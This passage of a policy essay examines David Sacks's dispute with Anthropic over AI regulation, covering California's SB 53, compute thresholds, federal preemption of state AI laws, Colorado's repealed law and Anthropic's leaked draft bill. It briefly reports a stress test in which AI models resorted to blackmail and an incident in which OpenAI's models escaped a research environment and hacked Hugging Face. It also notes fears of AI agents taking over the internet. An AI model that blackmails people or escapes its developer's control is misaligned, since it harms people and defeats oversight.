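Anthropic did help advance one important law, California's SB 53, which was passed in 2025 and covers frontier models. Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major lab to back it. Krishnan, Sacks's White House colleague, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He had a point about the law's reach, since developers are unlikely to build a separate model for one state.

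But "principally responsible" goes much too far. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already got a stricter bill through the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Clark said Anthropic backed SB 53 because federal progress was slow, according to The Decoder. Many other state AI bills deal with issues such as deepfakes, hiring and children's use of chatbots. The Colorado law that Sacks complains about deals with discrimination, which is not really what Clark was afraid of. Others in the AI industry were also spending heavily to oppose regulation. Gizmodo cited more than $100 million that Silicon Valley firms had put into new political groups.

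Sacks also thinks Anthropic manufactures the fear. His main example is a study in which its researchers got AI models to resort to blackmail. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an *All-In* episode, he says they went through more than 200 prompts to get an alarming result and then promoted it on television. This is a fair complaint about publicity, because a stress test can show that a model can do something without showing how often it would. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident, which did not involve Anthropic, is much better evidence for the warnings than the blackmail study.

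### Who has to comply with SB 53?

SB 53 has two cutoffs. A "frontier developer" has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The startup and the newcomer in this table are invented.

| Developer | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Main duties under SB 53 |
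|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 10²⁵ FLOPs | $20 million | None as a frontier developer |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | $100 million | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Anthropic | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs | $65 billion, at its August 2026 pace | The newcomer's duties, plus a public safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |

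Reaching even the lower tier, at 10²⁶ operations, costs about $140 million if an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. Anthropic's revenue is about 130 times the higher cutoff. Amodei said in his October statement that the company had supported the $500 million exemption and proposed an early version of it. No one needs the state's approval to release a model. The charge is therefore weak as a description of SB 53, although more companies will cross a fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper.

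A law without exemptions could burden small developers far more than large ones. If independent testing cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the invented startup's revenue and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this objection to Amodei's later call for independent safety tests, arguing that only wealthy companies could afford them.

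Exemptions for small companies may not protect open-weight developers, because money is only part of their difficulty. They also cannot recall a model after release. Sacks predicts that regulators will adopt safety standards that open models cannot meet by design, which would amount to a ban. He has some reason to worry. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that states should keep a role in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. A strict rule of that sort could prohibit open weights.

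In July 2026 Sacks also complained about efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft, which he said would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he cited the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor as examples, saying both had built on China's Kimi K2.5.

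Sacks's claim about open models is the strongest part of his case, but it doesn't show that such rules would be wrong. If a model is dangerous partly because nobody can recall it, a rule aimed at that danger will burden open developers more, no matter who proposed it. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, a reasonable goal that is hard to write into law.

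### What Anthropic gains, and whether that is why it warns

Anthropic has a strong commercial position to protect, and a company that is ahead may welcome a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. In arguing for a coordinated slowdown, Amodei himself promised that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

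Anthropic's position has also had drawbacks for the company. Its warnings annoyed an administration that buys its software and can restrict its models, and the frontier rules it supports apply to Anthropic itself. A slowdown might also help rivals catch up. Perhaps the surest benefit is to its reputation, which Anthropic gets even if no law passes. Amodei says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company.

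The evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about AI risk. Amodei was working on it by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he told readers to "avoid doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of treating AI risk. That advice would be odd if he simply wanted to frighten the public as much as possible. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of covering companies and judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

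But sincere people can talk themselves into rules that suit their employer. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Both writers share Sacks's suspicion of the company but reject his conclusion that the government should stay out.

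### The "DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", Kahn reported. Amodei responded to Baker's wider criticism in a post on X, saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had favored exempted companies with low revenue or training costs, or covered only the most advanced models.

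Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He said models would have to wait for testing and approval, and China would not adopt the same constraints. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks believes it is "too powerful to centralize".

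On *All-In* he also attacked a plan for a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Amodei and Altman were among the plan's supporters. According to Shortform, Sacks said the body would be self-regulating in name only and would really be a government agency that approved models before release. He added that FINRA mainly protects big banks from startups.

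Kahn replied that San Francisco's sandwich shops face more regulation than AI labs do at the federal level, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that big chains can comply more easily, but thought the public was better off with food safety rules than without them. He made a similar argument about cars, and noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content.

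The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. It is less useful for judging an approval body, because a restaurant doesn't need a permit for each new dish. New drugs and airliners are closer cases, because regulators approve them before sale. That process is slow and expensive, and a few large companies dominate both industries, though much of that dominance is due to the cost of developing the products. Sacks's objection to approval before release is reasonable. He weakens it by treating nearly every rule as a step toward approval, when SB 53 doesn't require developers to get approval before release.

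### Washington's own power over releases

Sacks said on *All-In* in March 2026 that making companies go to Washington for permission to release models would be "excessively heavy-handed". The administration he had just left moved in that direction in June, when Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Amodei thought the framework was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 10, 2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

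Two days later Commerce imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, although Trump's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Voluntary access is compatible with what Sacks had said, at least while a company can refuse without being penalized. The export controls are much harder to reconcile with his position, because they gave the government the veto he had warned about and lacked the published tests of an ordinary approval process. In Kahn's and Shortform's accounts of the August dispute, he attacks the body Amodei wanted but doesn't mention the power Commerce had already used. That doesn't mean he approved of that power, but his objection to the body should apply to it too.

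The June episode also complicates the claim of regulatory capture. Anthropic had just asked the government for more power to block models when the government used its existing power against Anthropic. Britain began studying how losing access to American models would harm it. Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion to Sacks. He argues that since the government can already block releases, a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge in court would be better than improvisation.

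### Slowing down without a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek similar arrangements with China and other authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would need government support because it was legally difficult.

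Sacks told the labs to slow down on their own. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would not suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or let an approval process replace product liability. In his view, lawsuits and market pressure already discipline the companies. He took the same position with CBS News, whose headline put responsibility for safety on the developers.

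Liability has the advantage that developers don't have to wait for approval. It also does little to protect rich companies from competition, because they have more to lose in court than poor ones. But a court can make a developer pay only after someone has suffered harm. The prospect of paying should make the developer careful, but only up to the value of the company. A startup worth $50 million has the same $50 million to lose whether its model does $100 million of damage or $100 billion. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Compensation may do very little good if many people die or if people cannot shut an AI down.

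Proof is another difficulty, because a victim might have to show which model contributed to an attack and whether the fault lay with its developer or with someone who had modified an open copy. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove negligence. But Europe also has the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks in advance, so it is a poor example of relying on liability alone.

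Amodei responded to this part of Sacks's case in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation "in addition to" product liability and opposing any law that would weaken that liability. Amodei and Sacks therefore agree on keeping product liability.

A lab can slow down alone for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But a lab that paused for longer could lose its lead, which is why the labs want an agreement. Agreements among competitors to hold back their products are suspect under antitrust law, so when Sacks tells the labs to agree but refuses an antitrust waiver, he may be recommending something their lawyers would forbid.

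His worry about a cartel is still reasonable. If the leading labs could set a common pace in private, they could protect their profits and call it safety. Sacks would have them coordinate openly, through published papers, conferences and technical standards. That would help with testing methods, but it wouldn't stop a company that preferred to race. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Anthropic had chosen. Karpf criticizes such monitoring for a different reason, arguing that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

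### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and labs could pay those evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. The bill would also preempt some state laws.

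Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill made AI safety advocates "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. To him, the bill seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Cimino replied that the harm thresholds came from California law and that Commerce would be able to ask a federal court to block a model. He promised to revise the preemption language.

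Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". On December 7, however, Amodei said that his staff had written it after requests from congressional offices and had gone beyond their task, and that he hadn't read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This makes the draft weaker evidence of his own intentions, though it is still evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought worth asking for.

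The draft supports a charge of regulatory capture, but it only partly supports the one Sacks makes. A high bar for government action, evaluators paid by the labs and fewer state laws would all suit a large AI company. But they would also protect its biggest competitors, and they are nearly the opposite of the strict approval regime Sacks says Anthropic wants.

Sacks himself objected to the bill's reach. After spending the summer mocking a DMV for AI, he conceded on October 17 that "some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But the draft set the frontier threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs, and he warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

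Sacks returned to the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs on November 30, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay called for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on AI systems improving themselves. Its proposals would leave states free to go further in most areas. Sacks replied that the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

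He has a point here. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already crossed it in 2024. On the same assumptions about chips and prices as before, a training run at the threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Either a revenue exemption like the one in SB 53 or a higher threshold would remove most of the problem.

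## His campaign to override state AI laws

Sacks was against state AI regulation before he had a government job. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year before signing SB 53. The bill would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024) wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it would have set a national standard in practice, because no federal law existed. Developers would also have needed independent audits and a way to shut a model down, as Mills notes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

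Few startups spend $100 million to train a model, so SB 1047 would have spared most of the companies Sacks says he wants to protect. Opponents worried that if California held Meta responsible for what other people did with its open-weight models, Meta might stop releasing them, and startups would lose free models to build on. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

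### The case for one national rule

Sacks mostly argues that complying with differing state laws is costly. "You have 50 different states running in 50 different directions," he said in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) reports that he also said small companies and startups would struggle with that.

Two sets of rules that take effect on January 1, 2027, show what he means. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's new law on automated decisions with California's rules. Suppose a small company uses software to score job applicants, and a recruiter studies the scores before choosing. Colorado's law covers the software if the score materially influences the choice, however small the company is. California's rules cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment, and only businesses above certain limits,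 such as about $28 million in annual revenue. The company would owe applicants a notice in Colorado and probably nothing in California, but it would have to study both sets of rules to learn this. Colorado's notice costs little, but the legal advice may be expensive, and a large company can spread that expense over many more customers.

Sacks also argues that AI is inherently interstate commerce. In a December 2025 post on X, he described a model developed in one state, trained in another, run in a third and delivered everywhere over national networks. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't oblige the states to wait. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), that ruling means states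 generally stay within the Constitution unless they deliberately favor their own businesses over outsiders. The AI laws Sacks opposes don't deliberately favor in-state businesses.

The wording of Colorado's 2024 law weakens Sacks's complaint that bias rules force developers to distort outputs. The law, his main example, defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Bullock, who thinks it was a bad law, concludes that it could have required an untruthful output only if some other valid law already did. Sacks's worry that developers will soften accurate answers in advance is better founded, because they cannot always predict what a court will call unlawful.

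Sacks has been careless with the numbers. At Davos in January 2026 he worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Fortune, 2026), but that is roughly the number of bills. Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown* counts over 1,000 bills introduced in 2025 and 38 states that passed at least one measure. The National Conference of State Legislatures put the number of measures adopted at around 100, so Sacks overstated the total by a factor of about ten. Some of those measures hardly burden anyone, such as North Dakota's ban on stalking people with a robot and Montana's protection of a right to own and use computing power. The case for preemption would be more convincing if it rested on the few laws that are a real burden.

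### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Sacks supported the moratorium publicly, while Senator Ted Cruz of Texas did much of the legislative work. To fit the Senate's budget rules, Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would have to pause their AI laws if they took a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole clause. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

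Fewer senators opposed the clause than voted to strike it, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once he knew he had lost. But he would not have lost if Republicans had been united.

In November, House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for a single federal standard, and Sacks pushed for the measure from the White House. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it.

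By then the White House had an alternative, a draft executive order that had leaked in November. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) covered the draft's plan to have the Justice Department challenge state laws. Bullock quotes the draft as blaming such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had used almost the same words about Anthropic a month earlier, which is fairly good evidence that he influenced the draft. The White House removed the phrase, along with an attack on SB 53, before Trump signed the order on December 11.

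### What the December 2025 order does

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives Sacks a role in every section that assigns work. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

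The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, consulting Sacks among others. The list had to include any law that makes models alter "truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with listed laws would become ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for the federal broadband money they had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock gives an estimate of more than $21 billion for that money. Other agencies would consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with such laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them.

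Two independent regulators also got instructions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when a state law requiring changes to AI outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deception.

Sacks and Kratsios had to write a legislative recommendation for Congress. They could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the order allowed for further exemptions. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation. Bullock points out that the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one.

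None of these steps cancels a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but federal law here means acts of Congress, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order only directs the president's own officials. Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. An FTC policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, and Bullock found no case in which the commission used its authority over deceptive practices to override state civil rights or consumer protection laws.

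The threat to funding is more serious because it might work even if the government would lose in court. Congress set a formula for the broadband money without mentioning AI, so states would have a decent argument. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to attach immigration conditions to transportation grants. But the broadband statute makes the government's decisions unusually hard to overturn, and a delay of several years could scare off a state legislature. Bullock cites Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who observed during the fight over the moratorium that small conservative states need this money while California and New York can do without it. The threat would therefore be weakest against the states whose laws Sacks objects to most.

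The administration was slow to use these measures. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that a January 9 memo established the task force on time, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that Commerce's list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were due on March 11 and still unfinished on April 24. The FCC's 90-day deadline had not started by then, because it runs from the publication of Commerce's list.

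### Colorado

Trump's order named only one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024. The law covered "high-risk" systems involved in decisions about education, employment, financial services, healthcare and housing, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also required impact assessments, disclosures and public summaries of risks.

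Colorado's own leaders were unhappy with the state's AI law. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, later supported federal preemption partly to get rid of it, and the legislature delayed its effective date to June 30, 2026. On March 17, 2026, a policy group that Polis had formed published a draft bill to repeal and replace the law, as ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* recounts.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, arguing that an AI model is protected expression. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The department didn't wait for Commerce's list. The order's text doesn't require a referral from Commerce, although the law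 firm Baker Botts had described one as a necessary first step. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, Sacks had invested in xAI before he took office. He had left the White House a month before the department acted.

The equal protection argument is more serious than the charge of forced falsehood, because the diversity exemption really was in the statute. But a court that accepted the broad version of the argument might also have to question federal employment law, which has long prohibited some practices that disadvantage a protected group even when no one intends to discriminate.

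Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause of the state's AI law. It says a federal magistrate judge agreed four days later to protect companies from penalties until two weeks after any ruling on an injunction. Colorado repealed the law on May 14, before a court had to rule on it, and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Under the new law, businesses will have to tell people when software will help make an important decision about them, starting January 1, 2027. After an unfavorable decision, they will also have to explain the software's role and let the person correct wrong data.

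Sacks can count the repeal as a win, but Colorado probably deserves most of the credit. Polis's group had drafted a replacement before anyone sued, and the lawsuit mainly added pressure to finish it before June 30. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply with the new law. Weiser's office has kept the January date and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

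In July the FTC (2026) proposed its policy statement. Its example of a state law that federal law may override was Colorado's 2024 law, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that it could not preempt laws Congress had left in place, and that letting the commission judge whether AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

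### The Republican case against preemption

Democrats could not have stopped the moratorium on their own, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Sacks's most damaging opponents were Republicans who shared his general dislike of regulation but did not trust the companies he wanted to free from it.

Many of them object on principle to Washington taking power from the states. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. When she found out, she called it a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no. She argued that restricting the states for ten years was dangerous because nobody knew what AI would be able to do by then. After Trump announced his order, DeSantis made the constitutional point that a president could not preempt state law, though Congress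 might be able to.

Concerns about child safety had more influence on votes. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, held a hearing in September 2025 at which parents described children who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. He then co-sponsored a bill to ban AI companions for minors. State legislatures were already working on such rules, and a moratorium would have put them on hold while Congress deliberated.

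The absence of a federal replacement is, to my reading of the votes, what made the 2025 proposals so hard to defend.

Blackburn said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech that would leave states unable to deal with censorship, apps that prey on children, intellectual property theft, and data centers' demands for power and water. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, dismissed the order as unenforceable and accused the "tech bros" around the president of driving away his voters to enrich themselves.

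Sacks answered on X in December 2025 with assurances on what he called the four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He said preemption would leave generally applicable state laws in place, including those against child sexual abuse material, and would not force any town to accept a data center. He said creators had nothing to lose because copyright was already a federal matter. He also said the main censorship threat came from Democratic states and that only the federal government could stop them.

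Sacks's answer on communities is the best supported, because the order directed him and Kratsios to leave most data-center rules alone. His answer on creators is incomplete. Copyright is federal law, but states protect people's voices and likenesses, and Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations.

A "generally applicable" law doesn't single out AI, so his assurance on child safety would not have covered a law written for chatbots. The order's exemption was broader, but Utah soon had reason to doubt how much protection it offered. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, sponsored a bill requiring large AI developers to publish plans to protect the public and children. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leadership that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. Axios described such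 calls to state legislators as a "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy.

### From the March framework to the midterms

On March 20, 2026, six days before Sacks gave up his post, the White House released the recommendation that Trump had assigned to him and Kratsios. In it, the administration asked Congress to adopt a unified federal approach and limit the states' power over AI developers. Axios wrote that the four-page document was more a list of priorities than a plan, and that Republicans would have trouble fitting all of it into a bill that could win Democratic votes.

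On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

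The draft answered the objection that preemption would leave nothing in place of state law. It was also much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A bar on laws about developing models would clearly threaten SB 53, but it might not affect many rules on how employers, landlords or banks use AI, which cause much of the patchwork Sacks complains about. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By October the same two members were backing the FRONTIER Act, the bill Hashim preferred to Anthropic's leaked draft.

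States meanwhile kept passing AI laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, found that legislators had retreated from sweeping bills, often because governors thought them too hard on the industry, and were passing narrower ones on chatbots, employment and catastrophic risk. Connecticut, for example, now requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. Governors were already vetoing broad bills before the order, though Sacks might claim some credit for the narrower ones.

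In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, Florida, a Republican state led by Ron DeSantis, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, a restriction that goes well beyond anything in California's SB 53.

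Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects more congressional oversight of AI companies. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the result won't end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard. Some opponents of regulation would welcome a federal standard under some conditions. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, sees possible benefits in the Democratic senator's proposal if it preempts state law.

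Sacks could not get Congress to preempt state AI laws when Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats will now want more in return for preemption, probably including stricter duties on developers than Sacks has been willing to accept, and Trump can veto any bill he thinks goes too far. Until they reach a deal, companies will have to follow the state laws.
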